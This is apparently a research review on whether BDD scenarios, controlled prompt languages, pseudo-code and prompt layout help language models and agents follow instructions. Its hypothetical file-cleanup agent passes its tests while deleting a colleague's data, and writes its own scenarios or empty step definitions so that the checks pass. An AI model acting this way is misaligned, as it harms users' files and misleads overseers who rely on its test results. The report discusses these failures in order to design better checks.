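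The BDD groups weren't significantly faster than the plain-text groups, and their tests didn't cover significantly more code or catch significantly more of the planted faults. The BDD group tested 0.52 requirements per minute on one of the two vehicles, compared with 0.58 for the plain-text group, and 0.69 compared with 0.67 on the other. Video recordings showed that BDD students spent roughly a quarter to a half of their time on the hierarchy and names that the tool required. Professionals would presumably spend less time on this.

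Communication was the exception. On a scale from −2 to +2, the BDD groups averaged 1.27 and 1.18, and the plain-text groups −0.05 and 0.01. The difference is very large, but the questionnaire favoured BDD. One item asked about the link between the tests and the code, which criteria in a Word document can hardly have. Students also rated BDD better at exposing gaps before development, although the code already existed when they began. They had learned about BDD in the same course, so some ratings may reflect what they had heard about its advantages.

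There is little other evidence. *Crowdsourced Behavior-Driven Development* (2019) cites a study of 22 developers in which BDD raised software quality by 2% compared with test-driven development and by 5% compared with traditional iterative testing. Couto, Marczak and colleagues (2022) studied novice teams in *On the Characterization of Behavior-Driven Development Adoption Benefits* and still saw no consolidated evidence of the benefits. Binamungu (2023) mapped the research from 2006 to 2021 in *Behaviour Driven Development*, partly because few reviews of it existed. A mapping study classifies research, so it doesn't produce a combined estimate of how well BDD works.

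### The talk, the notation or the tests

BDD combines a conversation, a notation and a set of automated tests, and surveys can't separate their effects because most respondents adopted all three. "Better communication" seems to come from the conversation, and "the team can run the specification" clearly depends on the tests. The use of terms from the users' field could come from either the conversation or the notation.

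Experienced practitioners disagree about which parts of BDD to keep. Keogh (2013), in *Behavior-Driven Development*, says that teams benefit considerably from talking about scenarios even if they never write them down or automate them, but that automating scenarios without talking about them isn't BDD. In *How to manage and maintain feature files*, a discussion thread that Robert Sabourin opened in 2019, North says he has almost always written his examples directly as test code. He wants the tests to produce readable text when they run, and thinks most people misuse feature files by using them at all. Another participant, Andrew Premdas, can rarely interest stakeholders in his scenarios but writes them anyway because they help him name things and design the code.

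If all of them are right about their own work, each part has some value without the others. Wang and Wagner's experiment offers a little support for the notation and the tests, since all the groups had the same explaining sessions and the BDD groups still rated communication higher. But it can't separate the effect of the notation from that of the tests, because the plain-text groups had neither. None of these studies had two teams discuss the same examples and then record them, one as scenarios and the other as ordinary paragraphs.

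The conversation matters for the larger question because it supplies missing facts. For example, one person asks what happens if the account is overdrawn, and another has to decide. Writing "Given" in front of a line doesn't prompt anyone to ask that, although having to think of another example might. One respondent to Binamungu and colleagues worried that teams mistake the mechanics of automation and written specifications for the purpose, which is to share knowledge and discover edge cases.

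### What a passing suite leaves open

In the same thread, the consultant George Dinwiddie says that Gherkin is a language for describing examples, not for specifying software. This distinction matters for scope creep. Each scenario gives a starting state, an event, and a condition that must hold afterwards. An agent passes the suite if the condition holds in every scenario, so it can do anything in starting states that no scenario sets up. Even in the states that are set up, it can do anything the conditions don't mention.

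The cash machine example that de Alcântara Júnior and colleagues use has a second scenario, in which a customer has too little money and the bank declines the withdrawal. The example's step definitions check only whether the result is "successful" or "declined", so a program that took 400 from Alice's account when she asked for 200 would pass both scenarios.

Suppose the cleanup suite has one scenario for an old file that should go to the archive and another for a file with no clear owner. The agent archives the first file, leaves the second in place and reports it. Both scenarios pass, even though the agent then deletes a colleague's results table because it belongs to an old experiment.

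The Gherkin version near the start of this report includes a scenario about "any other file" to prevent this. The wording covers every other file, but running the scenario as a test requires a step definition that creates a particular one, perhaps a table that somebody edited yesterday. The test therefore checks only one example of the general rule, and an agent that leaves that table alone but moves a three-month-old log would pass.

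The author could add negative scenarios, each forbidding one action in one folder. Forbidding five actions (deleting, renaming, editing, moving and changing permissions) in ten folders takes 50 scenarios, and an eleventh folder would still be unprotected. BDD practitioners would consider 50 scenarios too many. Keogh recommends automating a couple of examples of failed validation, rather than all 32 possible failures on a screen, and leaving the rest to smaller tests. That is sensible for explaining a rule to colleagues, who will generalise from two cases, but it leaves most of the forbidden actions untested.

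An invariant is much shorter, because it covers every file without naming them:

```gherkin
Scenario: Nothing else changes
  Given a test copy of the shared drive and a list of approved moves
  When the agent runs the cleanup on the copy
  Then only the approved moves and the new report have changed the copy
```

The last line needs a step definition that compares the whole drive before and after:

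```js
Then('only the approved moves and the new report have changed the copy', function () {
  const expected = applyMoves(this.before, this.approvedMoves);
  const actual = listFiles(this.drive);  // each path, with its contents
  delete actual[this.reportPath];        // ignore the new report
  assert.deepEqual(actual, expected);
});
```

If *A* is the set of paths that the agent may change, the rule is that after(*p*) = before(*p*) for every path *p* outside *A*. Specialists in formal specification call this a frame condition. Deleting the results table violates this rule, even though nobody thought of results tables when writing it.

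The sentence takes little effort to write, whether in prose or in Gherkin. Most of the effort goes into working out *A*. Someone has to list the approved moves, which means settling what "old" means and who owns what. They also have to allow for legitimate changes such as the report, temporary files and logs. On the live drive, colleagues may be saving their own work during the cleanup, and the test would wrongly attribute their edits to the agent. Running the test on a copy avoids this, but someone has to make and store the copy.

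The comparison also covers only the drive, so it would miss an email the agent sent or a sensitive file it read without permission. Following Reqnroll's manual makes such gaps more likely, because it tells test writers to check only outcomes that a user or an external system can observe, and to resist looking in the database. This keeps tests from depending on internal details, but a scope check has to look in places the user normally doesn't.

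Rose writes that automated examples give an organisation confidence that they will prevent side effects. That confidence is justified only for side effects that a test checks for. North was more careful in the original article, warning that tests create a false sense of security if they don't describe a system's behaviour comprehensively.

A passing test is also weaker evidence of how an agent will behave next time than it is for ordinary software. The bank's withdrawal code will normally treat the same account the same way tomorrow, but a language-model agent may act differently on the real drive than it did on the copy, so a clean trial run doesn't guarantee a clean real one. The comparison has to run again after the real cleanup, when it can detect damage but not prevent it.

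### When the agent writes the scenarios

Keogh describes developers who get bored with conversations and start writing the scenarios alone. Everyone likes the shorter planning meetings, but the developers then deliver the wrong thing, and the analysts no longer want to read the long, dull feature files that might have revealed the mistake. An agent that writes its own scenarios from a one-line request starts in the same position. If it takes "old" in the request to describe the experiment, it will write a scenario in which yesterday's results table goes to the archive, write a step definition that checks for this, and pass a test that shows only that it acted consistently with its misreading.

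Her remedy for human teams transfers quite well to agents. She recommends that developers write the scenarios and send them straight back to the analysts, who look for anything misunderstood or missing. An agent can draft scenarios in seconds, but the user has limited attention for reviewing them. Human teams already have this problem. Respondents to Binamungu and colleagues complained that people outside testing weren't interested in test cases, however easy they were to read. An agent should probably ask about two or three doubtful cases rather than present forty scenarios for approval. For example, it could ask, "Somebody edited this table yesterday, but the experiment ended last year. Should I archive it?" The user could answer in a few seconds, and the answer would settle what "old" means.

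*Epic-Organized vs. Requirement-Aligned Gherkin* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT models consistently wrote too few scenarios about failures, so its own prompt requires at least one negative or edge-case scenario for each feature. This guarantees such a scenario, but the scenario may not forbid the action the user would mind most. Models can also leave out or invent requirements, as Hassani and colleagues' reviewers found in Gherkin that models had derived from food-safety law.

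Agents can take over some of the programming. De Alcântara Júnior and colleagues built a system that explores a project, writes the step definitions, runs them and repairs them. It got 77 of 171 scenarios to run successfully, compared with 22 for the best model that wrote the code in a single attempt. It cost about ten cents per scenario instead of half a cent, still far less than a programmer's time. But a scenario can run successfully without checking the right thing, and the researchers call for metrics that cover both whether it runs and what it checks.

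That weakness is more serious when the same agent does the task, writes the scenarios and writes the code behind them, because an empty step definition always passes. So a person or a separate program should write the comparison for an invariant such as "nothing else changes", and keep it where the agent can't edit it.

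## Do language models carry out controlled or code-like instructions better than prose?

The most useful tests compare how a model carries out the same instructions written in two forms. Most of them used models from 2023 and 2024, and a newer one compares single sentences rather than whole languages.

### The grammar of CNL-P

CNL-P, the prompt language that Xing and colleagues proposed, has labelled blocks. Only the persona block is required, and it must include a role. Constraints are named rules, and types list the values that a variable may take or the fields of a record.

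The worker has inputs, outputs and a main flow of numbered commands. A command can give the model a step to carry out, call an outside program, ask the user for input or display a message. Commands in a sequential block run in order, while commands in an IF block run only under a condition. Here is a CNL-P prompt for one file of the cleanup:

```
[DEFINE_AGENT: CleanupAgent "Archives old experiment files"]
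  [DEFINE_PERSONA:]
    ROLE: Archivist for the vision team
  [END_PERSONA]
  [DEFINE_CONSTRAINTS:]
    Deletion: Never delete a file
  [END_CONSTRAINTS]
  [DEFINE_TYPES:]
    Status = ["old", "current", "unclear"]
  [END_TYPES]
  [DEFINE_VARIABLES:]
    _file: text
    _status: Status
  [END_VARIABLES]
  [DEFINE_WORKER: "Deals with one file" ArchiveWorker]
    [INPUTS]
      <REF> _file </REF>
    [END_INPUTS]
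    [MAIN_FLOW]
      [SEQUENTIAL_BLOCK]
        COMMAND-1 [COMMAND Decide whether <REF> _file </REF> is old
                   RESULT _status: Status SET]
      [END_SEQUENTIAL_BLOCK]
      [IF_BLOCK <REF> _status </REF> is "old"]
        COMMAND-2 [COMMAND Move <REF> _file </REF> to /archive/experiments]
      [END_IF_BLOCK]
    [END_MAIN_FLOW]
  [END_WORKER]
[END_AGENT]
```

COMMAND-1 stores its result under a name, the type limits that result to three values, and the IF block shows that only old files move. The prompt has no instruction for a file whose status is "unclear". That gap is probably easier to spot here than in prose, because the prompt lists the three values in one place.

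Few people would write this by hand, so Xing and colleagues built a converter by giving a language model instructions for translating prose into CNL-P. In one of their published conversions, the original prompt told the model to act as a do-it-yourself expert and ended with a request for help with an outdoor seating area. The converter put that request into a DISPLAY command, so a program that followed the prompt literally would show the user their own request and stop. A language model would probably help with the seating anyway, but it would have to ignore what the command means.

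### The execution test

Xing and colleagues tested whether models could carry out CNL-P prompts without any explanation of the language. They sampled 50 instances from each of six classification tasks, including questions on professional law, probability problems, and deciding whether a title suits a paragraph from a research paper. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Haiku, all from 2024. Each model received the task instructions in four styles: the original prose, CNL-P, and two prose templates, RISEN and RODES, which have headings such as role, steps and examples.

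Overall, CNL-P performed about as well as prose. That is a good result for the question being studied, since the unfamiliar notation didn't seem to confuse the models. However, this test doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that CNL-P improves the quality of responses. CNL-P showed clearer advantages when the prompts themselves were rated on qualities such as modularity.

The test could also have missed a modest difference in either direction, because with 50 instances, an accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. For each model and task, the best style scored 100 and each other style's score was its accuracy as a percentage of the best style's, so a style that got 20 of 50 answers right could still score 100.

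The comparison held the content roughly fixed, because the converter was instructed to translate the prose without adding details. But the tasks gave CNL-P little chance to help, since judging whether a title suits a paragraph doesn't require typed variables or an IF block. The models gave single answers without tools, so the test also couldn't show whether CNL-P keeps an agent within its scope.

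### Why pseudo-code looked better in 2023

An earlier study found a much larger advantage for code-like instructions. Mishra, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting with Pseudo-Code Instructions*, rewrote the instructions for 132 language tasks as pseudo-code, which looks like a program but doesn't have to run. In their style, part of the cleanup would look like this:

```python
def choose_action(file: str) -> str:
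    """Decide what to do with a file from the shared folder.
    Return "archive" for an old experiment file, else "leave"."""
    # check whether the file is old
    if is_old_experiment_file(file):
        return "archive"
    return "leave"
```

>>> choose_action("results.csv")
```

On classification tasks, pseudo-code raised the weighted F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, by 0.07 to 0.16. Across all tasks, the overlap between the models' answers and the reference answers rose by 12% to 38%.

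The pseudo-code added no steps to the original instructions, but it stated much of the task twice, in the English description under the function's name and again in the code. When the researchers removed parts of the prompts, they found that the description, the comments and the code structure all contributed to the gain. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from repetition.

The choice of models matters more for interpreting the result. Mishra and colleagues used versions of BLOOM and CodeGen with 2 to 7 billion parameters that had not been trained to follow instructions. They left out most instruction-trained models because those had already seen the tasks or couldn't process code properly. The largest CodeGen model scored 0.215 with prose and 0.375 with pseudo-code, which is only slightly above the 0.362 it would have scored by always guessing the most common answer.

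The last line of the prompt may explain part of this. It imitates a programmer calling a function in an interactive session, where the next line is normally the function's result. For a model trained only to continue text, that is a strong cue to produce a short answer. Models trained to follow instructions depend on that cue much less, so the 2023 gains are weak evidence about the agents people use now.

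### Training a model to write the pseudo-code itself

In *Training with Pseudo-Code for Instruction Following*, Kumar, Murthy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two versions of each of six base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One version learned to answer the user's prose request directly, while the other learned to restate it as pseudo-code before answering. The second version scored 8 to 21% higher, in relative terms, on instruction-following benchmarks.

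The evidence for code was clearest on instructions with deeply nested conditions. On the ComplexBench benchmark, all six models did better with pseudo-code training when an instruction contained at least three levels of "if this, then that". For example, Qwen2.5 7B rose from 0.24 to 0.38. With only one level, two of the six models did worse and one stayed the same. This is roughly what one would expect if code helps by making branches explicit, since a single branch is easy enough to follow in prose.

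However, the pseudo-code models restated the request before they answered, and the prose models didn't, so the improvement may have come from the extra step rather than the code. Testing a third group that restated the request in careful prose would help separate the two effects. Two Granite models were exceptions and got worse on FollowBench, which adds constraints one at a time, and the researchers couldn't find a pattern that explained it.

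Kumar and colleagues also prompted the base models to write pseudo-code, without fine-tuning them. Averaged over all the benchmarks, this did worse than pseudo-code training for every model, but on IFEval it did better for four of the six. IFEval checks a response's wording and format but not whether it completes the task, so prompting may have helped those four models follow surface rules without helping them complete the task.

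### One workflow in three formats

The test closest to an agent following a procedure is Xiao, Ma and colleagues' *FlowBench* (2024). It covers 51 scenarios, such as apartment searches and flight bookings, in which an agent talks to a user and calls tools. People wrote and checked each workflow as text. GPT-4 then converted it into Python-like code and into a flowchart in Mermaid, a text notation for diagrams. People checked that the content still matched.

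This design is close to the four-way comparison at the start of this report because it includes a version without the workflow and several versions with the same facts. The table shows the percentage of simulated conversations in which an agent that knew which scenario it was in achieved all the user's goals.

| Model | No workflow | Text | Code | Flowchart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1 | 41.7 | 43.2 | 42.7 |
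| GPT-4 Turbo | 31.9 | 41.5 | 37.8 | 40.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29.8 | 37.0 | 31.3 | 34.9 |

Adding the facts as text raised success by 6.6 to 9.6 percentage points. Rewriting that text as code then raised success by another 1.5 points for the strongest model, but lowered it by 3.7 for the middle one and 5.7 for the weakest. The benchmark has only 536 sessions, so the smaller differences could be chance, but adding the facts clearly mattered more than changing them to code. The trend also suggests that weaker models had trouble with code, though testing three models from one company isn't enough to establish that.

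Xiao and colleagues favour flowcharts, partly because flowcharts did best in a second test, in which each agent received the correct history of a conversation and only had to choose the next action. Flowcharts raised the tool-call score by 5.6 to 10.7 points over text. That advantage mostly disappeared in the full conversations, where each agent had to continue from its own earlier choices. A flowchart may help an agent find the current step without making it much more likely to finish the task.

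GPT-4 Turbo did better with all three formats at once than with any one of them, succeeding 45.3% of the time. The researchers think the formats complement each other. Three copies of the same text might have worked just as well, as with the repetition in the 2023 pseudo-code prompts, but they didn't test that.

### Branches and judgment

Suppose an agent is given the instruction "If the file is old, move it to the archive and tell Ana if it is large." The agent should probably tell Ana only about large files that it has moved. But "if it is large" could also apply to the move, and then small files would stay where they are. Indented code shows which actions depend on the size. Code can also use a variable name instead of "it", which helps when an instruction mentions several files.

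Long workflows contain many such choices, and models still struggled with them in 2025. *CCR-Bench* (Xue, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on workflows with conditional branches and nested procedures, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the paper's threshold. Newer models are much stronger, and the benchmark doesn't compare instruction formats, but it does show another way that code could help. By design, the workflows didn't say when a nested procedure should begin, so the model had to work that out. Someone writing the workflow in code would have to specify this by putting the call somewhere, though they could also specify it in prose.

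One argument against code-like prompts is that the notation may be unfamiliar. Models have seen enormous amounts of Python, but presumably almost no CNL-P. To follow a prompt in a new notation, a model has to apply rules it has rarely or never seen in use. Such prompts also tend to be longer than prose. One of Xing and colleagues' examples turns 82 words of prose about drawing images into about 30 lines of CNL-P, and leaves out the user's first request, for a red circle.

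Code is also a poor fit for tasks that need judgment. In the pseudo-code version of the cleanup, all the difficulty is in `is_old_experiment_file`, an undefined function. Mishra and colleagues' example for classifying the sentiment of a sentence also calls an undefined function to decide whether the sentiment is positive. The model has to interpret the function's name just as it would interpret a phrase. An author could replace the name with a fixed limit of 180 days, but that precise limit would sometimes be wrong if the real aim is to keep anything a colleague might still need.

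### Conditional wording and recent agents

By late 2026, researchers had tested sentence forms on much stronger agents. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, added one rule to the standing instruction files of 86 programming tasks. The rule told the agent to put a marker comment in every Python function that it added or changed, and it always appeared as the last line of the file. They wrote it in four ways:

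- **Direct:** add the comment to every function you add or modify.
- **Direct with a reason:** the same, because an audit system uses the comment to find functions that an agent has touched.
- **Conditional:** if you add or modify a function, add the comment.
- **Prohibitive:** never add or modify a function without the comment.

An agent complied only if every function it added or changed had the comment. The table shows the percentage of sessions in which the agent complied.

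| Model | Direct | With a reason | Conditional | Prohibitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0 | 77.2 | 64.2 | 70.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6 | 49.4 | 35.6 | 17.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7 | 20.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The direct, conditional and prohibitive versions require the same thing and differ only in wording, apart from the added reason. The conditional version did significantly worse than both direct versions for the first three models. Qwen3-Coder-Next almost never followed the rule in any form. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that a conditional rule is easier to overlook because the agent first has to judge whether its action meets the condition.

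This is a problem for the many constrained languages that encourage conditions. An EARS author could write "When the agent modifies a function, the agent shall add the comment", which has the same structure as the conditional version. EARS also has a template for rules that always apply, so the author could also write "The agent shall add the comment to every function it modifies." Tsuchida and colleagues tested neither sentence, but their results suggest the second would work better. Gherkin gives the author less choice, because a scenario normally has a "When" step.

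The prohibitive version did badly with Sonnet 5, but that is weak evidence about scope statements such as "delete no file", because an agent obeys the prohibitive version by adding a comment rather than by leaving something undone. The experiment also used one sentence for each style and one rather arbitrary rule, in tasks from only ten code repositories, so the gaps could partly reflect those particular sentences. Adding a reason made Sonnet 5 less likely to comply and gpt-oss-120b more likely, so a team that shares one instruction file among several agents can't assume that the same wording suits all of them.

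### How much vague wording harms a model

A constrained language is more useful if models often make mistakes because of poor wording. Villamizar, Fischbach and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Requirement Smells in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tested this with "requirement smells", signs of a badly written requirement such as passive voice or a vague term. They took 74 clear requirements for four small games, added smells to more and more of them, and had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 write the games in Java.

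DeepSeek-V3 passed 88.0% of the tests for a dice game when the requirements were clear and 77.6% when they had the most smells. GPT-4o's pass rate on a card game fell from 72.5% to 57.5%. Pass rates for other combinations of model and game hardly changed, and none of the trends was statistically significant after Villamizar and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

That lack of significance means very little, because each trend had only five points, one for each level of smells. With five points, even a perfectly steady decline has a p-value of 0.0167, so no decline could have met the corrected threshold of 0.0033.

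Some of the bad versions also leave out facts that a sentence template wouldn't restore. One clear requirement says that the player with the most points wins, but its bad version says only that one player shall be the winner. Another bad version drops "but not 2" from a rule about even numbers, so that rule conflicts with the one for 2.

An earlier paper, *On the Impact of Requirements Smells in Prompts* (2025), tested how well models match requirements with the code that implements them. The models generally coped with poor requirements, and passive voice and vague pronouns seemed less harmful than inconsistent or ambiguous statements. Style rules that only ban the passive voice are therefore unlikely to help a model much.

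Yang and colleagues studied what happens when a prompt leaves out requirements, using 60 requirements for explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models satisfied it by 22.6% on average, but the effect depended on the kind of requirement. Models almost always satisfied 70.7% of the unstated requirements about format, compared with 22.9% of the conditional ones, such as warning a traveller about the weather.

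Stating every requirement can also make models follow each one less reliably. A model met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt, but GPT-4o's average fell to 85.0% when the prompt contained 19. Yang and colleagues used a program to search for the best subset of requirements to state, which improved overall performance by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%.

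A template that makes the author fill every slot could therefore add text the model doesn't need. If space is short, authors can often leave out formatting instructions but should keep unusual conditions. In the cleanup, a model might well produce a tidy report without being told how, but it's less likely to guess what to do with an old file that the release still needs.

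## Does the layout of a prompt change how many instructions are obeyed?

A prompt with many requirements can present them in paragraphs, in a table, or as bullets under headings. It can also enclose them in XML tags, which are labels in angle brackets that mark where a section begins and ends. Most constrained specification languages impose some layout of this kind. If layout alone made models obey more instructions, prompt writers could get part of the benefit of these languages by adding headings and bullets, without learning a language.

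### Why layout once looked so important

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only trivial details of prompts for 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, such as using "PASSAGE:" instead of "Passage:" or changing the spacing between fields. On one task, the accuracy of the open model LLaMA-2-13B varied by up to 76 percentage points between equivalent versions, but the median spread among ten random versions was 7.5 points. Versions that worked well for one model often didn't work well for another.

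*Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024) tested prompts with the same content in plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML. On a multiple-choice exam, GPT-3.5 scored 59.7% with JSON and 50.0% with Markdown, while a late-2023 version of GPT-4 scored 73.9% with JSON and 81.2% with Markdown. An older GPT-4 solved 76% of the Python problems in the HumanEval benchmark when they were in plain text and 22% when they were in JSON. The paper's significance tests compared the best and worst layouts, which were picked after the scores were known, and this makes the differences look more certain than they are.

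Part of the sensitivity to layout that early studies reported probably came from how they scored answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) found that rigid scoring often marked correct answers as wrong because they didn't have the expected form, and that models looked much less sensitive when a language model judged the meaning of their answers. Sclar and colleagues mainly compared the probabilities a model gave to the permitted answers, one of the methods the 2025 paper criticises.

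### The same content in newer tests

Thureck, Kühnen and Jacobowitz (2026), in *PromptResponse*, returned to HumanEval with the newer GPT-4o and ran its 164 problems ten times each in five versions. The average pass rate was 90.1% in JSON, 89.0% in Markdown, 88.6% in the original layout and 87.3% in YAML. None of the three new layouts differed significantly from the original. These well-known problems may have been in GPT-4o's training data, which would make their layout matter less.

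Only the fifth version did clearly worse, at 74.8%. A small Mistral model had rewritten the problem descriptions in that version to make them clearer. GPT-4o failed all ten attempts on 18.3% of the rewritten problems, compared with 3.7% of the originals, so the rewriting had probably changed or dropped some requirements. Thureck and colleagues checked only a sample of the rewrites. Anyone who has a model tidy up a prompt should compare the result with the original line by line.

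The layout of a prompt can matter much less than the information in it. Kataoka, So and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking*, asked ten models whether ten systematic reviews reported everything that the PRISMA guideline requires. With the PRISMA checklist in the prompt, the models judged 78.7% to 79.7% of the items correctly, depending on whether the checklist was in Markdown, JSON, XML or plain text. Without the checklist, they judged 45.2% correctly.

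Adding the checklist raised accuracy by about 34 points, while changing its layout moved accuracy by at most one point. This comparison somewhat overstates the importance of content relative to layout, because a model without the checklist has to remember or guess what to check. With only ten reviews, the study could also have missed a difference of two or three points between layouts.

### From 10 rules to 160

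In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Netanel Eliav tested whether layout matters more when a prompt contains many rules. Five models each wrote short essays under 10, 20, 40, 80, 120 or 160 rules. Five rules were always present: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. Every other rule required or banned a particular word.

Eliav wrote the rules as Markdown, plain lines, prose or a table, and put them in either the system prompt or the user's message. Each model wrote 20 essays for every combination, and a program checked every rule. This table shows the percentage of essays that followed all the rules, with the layouts and placements combined.

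| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

With 80 rules, only four of the 800 essays were perfect, and with 120 or more none were. Perfect essays became this rare in every layout, but that alone is poor evidence that layout doesn't matter, because a better layout's advantage can't show up when almost every essay fails.

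The share of individual rules each model followed is more informative. The next table shows differences in that share, in percentage points. A positive number under a rule count means the model followed more rules when they were written in Markdown than in plain text. A positive number in the last column means it followed more rules when they were in the user's message than in the system prompt.

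| Model | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 | 160 | Placement, 160 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.8 | −1.2 | +0.3 | +1.2 | no clear difference |
| Gemini Flash | +1.5 | −1.1 | −0.7 | +5.1 | −1.7 | −0.8 | −8.7 |
| Claude Haiku | +0.8 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +1.3 | +1.8 | +2.1 | +6.6 |
| Qwen 35B | +0.3 | −0.3 | −1.4 | −2.4 | −2.4 | −4.8 | +5.1 |
| Qwen 27B | +2.3 | −0.5 | +1.6 | −0.6 | −1.0 | −0.7 | −1.8 |

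Markdown had no reliable advantage over plain text. The most consistent trend was in Qwen 35B, which did increasingly better with plain text than with Markdown as the list of instructions grew. For four of the five models, placement mattered at least as much as the choice between Markdown and plain text. But the same placement helped two of them and hurt the other two, so a developer can't know which placement is better without testing the model.

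Gemini Flash had much more trouble with prose and tables than the other models did. With 80 rules, its rule-following score was 10.7 points lower in prose than in plain text, and 15.0 points lower in a table. The other four models stayed within about 2.5 points of their plain-text scores. In many of the failed responses, Gemini returned what looked like a fragment of its hidden checking of the rules instead of an essay. An average over the five models would hide this failure.

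### Why long lists fail

Simple arithmetic explains much of the collapse. Suppose a model follows each rule with probability *p*, and its success on one rule has no bearing on its success on the others. Then it follows all *N* rules with probability

P(all *N* rules) = *p*^*N*

A model that follows each rule 95% of the time has about a 1.7% chance (0.95^80) of following all 80. To have a 50% chance, it would have to follow each rule about 99.1% of the time.

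By the same arithmetic, a small benefit from layout could still be worth having. If a layout raised *p* from 98% to 99%, the chance of following all 20 rules would rise from 67% to 82%. Eliav's experiment had only 40 essays per model for each layout and rule count, so a one-point difference could easily be due to chance. Its results are evidence against a large general advantage for Markdown, but they don't rule out a small one.

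For an agent, *N* should depend on how often each rule applies as well as how many rules there are. Even with a single rule, an agent that handles each file in the shared folder correctly 99% of the time has only a 13% chance of handling 200 files without a mistake.

### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that *p* stays the same as the list grows. With 10 rules, 93.8% of Sonnet 5's essays were perfect, which corresponds to a *p* of 99.4%. At that *p*, 77% of essays would be perfect with 40 rules, but only 23.8% were. The added rules were easier than the five permanent ones, so if anything the share of perfect essays should have been higher than predicted.

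*When Instructions Multiply* (2025) has a more extreme example from programming. When the only style rule was a limit on line length, Gemini 1.5 Pro followed it 99% of the time and Claude 3.5 followed it 97% of the time. With five other style rules in the prompt, those figures fell to 20% and 2%.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, fitted a curve to this decline. Averaged over 15 models, a model's chance of following a given rule was about 72.0% × 0.922^(*k*−1) when the prompt had *k* rules, so each additional rule cut that chance by about 8%.

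Averaging across models can also make the formula's prediction too low. With eight rules, Vasileva's models followed each rule about 41% of the time, so the formula predicts that they would follow all eight 0.08% of the time, but they did so 5.7% of the time. Mixing strong and weak models can produce a gap like this. If one model follows each rule 80% of the time and another only 2%, they also average 41%. But the stronger model follows all eight rules about 17% of the time and the weaker one almost never does, so the pair averages about 8%, roughly a hundred times the prediction.

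Within a single model, Vasileva found only weak correlations between failures on different rules. The formula is therefore a reasonable approximation if *p* was measured on the same model, with similar rules and a list of the same length.

Some rules also make others impossible to follow. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, drew random sets of up to 20 rules from a pool of 22. In 15 of the 231 possible pairs, no answer could satisfy both rules. For instance, an answer in valid JSON can't also have Markdown headings. A random set of 20 rules contains about 12 of those 15 pairs on average, so part of the measured decline comes from impossible requests. Roughly a tenth of the other pairs also failed together more often than the formula predicts, although a model could have satisfied both rules.

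So no single number describes how many instructions a model can follow. GPT-5.5, the strongest model Vasileva tested, followed every instruction less than half the time once there were seven, whereas all five models Eliav tested followed all ten instructions more than half the time. Vasileva's instructions were harder and included avoiding a certain letter throughout a text.

*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) used rules that each replaced one word with another. GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model, could handle 37 or 38 of them with 95% of the replacements correct, a far easier standard than getting them all right.

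### Position and checklists

If layout works by drawing attention to a rule, the rule's position in the prompt should matter too. Vasileva shuffled the rules and found almost no relation between a rule's position and the model's success. But *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that Claude, Gemini and Mixtral models followed later rules more often, while Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models did not.

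In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) studied the effect of an instruction's position in a real coding agent, Claude Code. The agent had to follow a marker-comment rule much like the one Tsuchida and colleagues used. McMillan varied the length of the instruction file from 25 to 500 lines, placed the rule in five different positions, split the instructions between files, and added a file that contradicted the rule.

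None of these changes had a detectable effect on compliance over 1,650 sessions. The programming task mattered much more, with compliance differing by 26 points between two of the tasks. The odds of compliance also fell by about 5.6% with each additional function the agent wrote in a session.

This doesn't contradict Eliav's results, because McMillan scored only one rule. An agent can reliably find one simple rule in a 500-line file and still miss several of the others. The evidence is also stronger for length than for position, where the experiment found no difference but couldn't rule one out.

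Repeating an instruction may help more than changing its position. Kutomanov describes an experiment by Mittal (2026) in which models had to follow formatting rules while working on a second task. The second task lowered compliance, but repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restored it to 90–100%. Compliance with prohibitions hardly fell, which is mildly encouraging for rules such as "delete nothing", though the prohibitions tested were about the form of an answer.

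Anand and Chattaraj reorganised prompts more thoroughly, having Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite lists of 8 to 20 rules as numbered checklists with a heading for each category. The share of rules followed rose by 11.0 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but didn't reliably change for Sonnet 4.6 itself. Sorting the rules into categories without rewriting them barely helped the two weaker models, and with 20 rules it lowered Sonnet's rate from 63% to 50%.

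Besides adding headings and numbers, the checklist merged overlapping rules, stated which rule takes precedence in a conflict, and ended with an instruction to verify every item. The order of precedence is new information for the model, so the gain can't all be due to layout.

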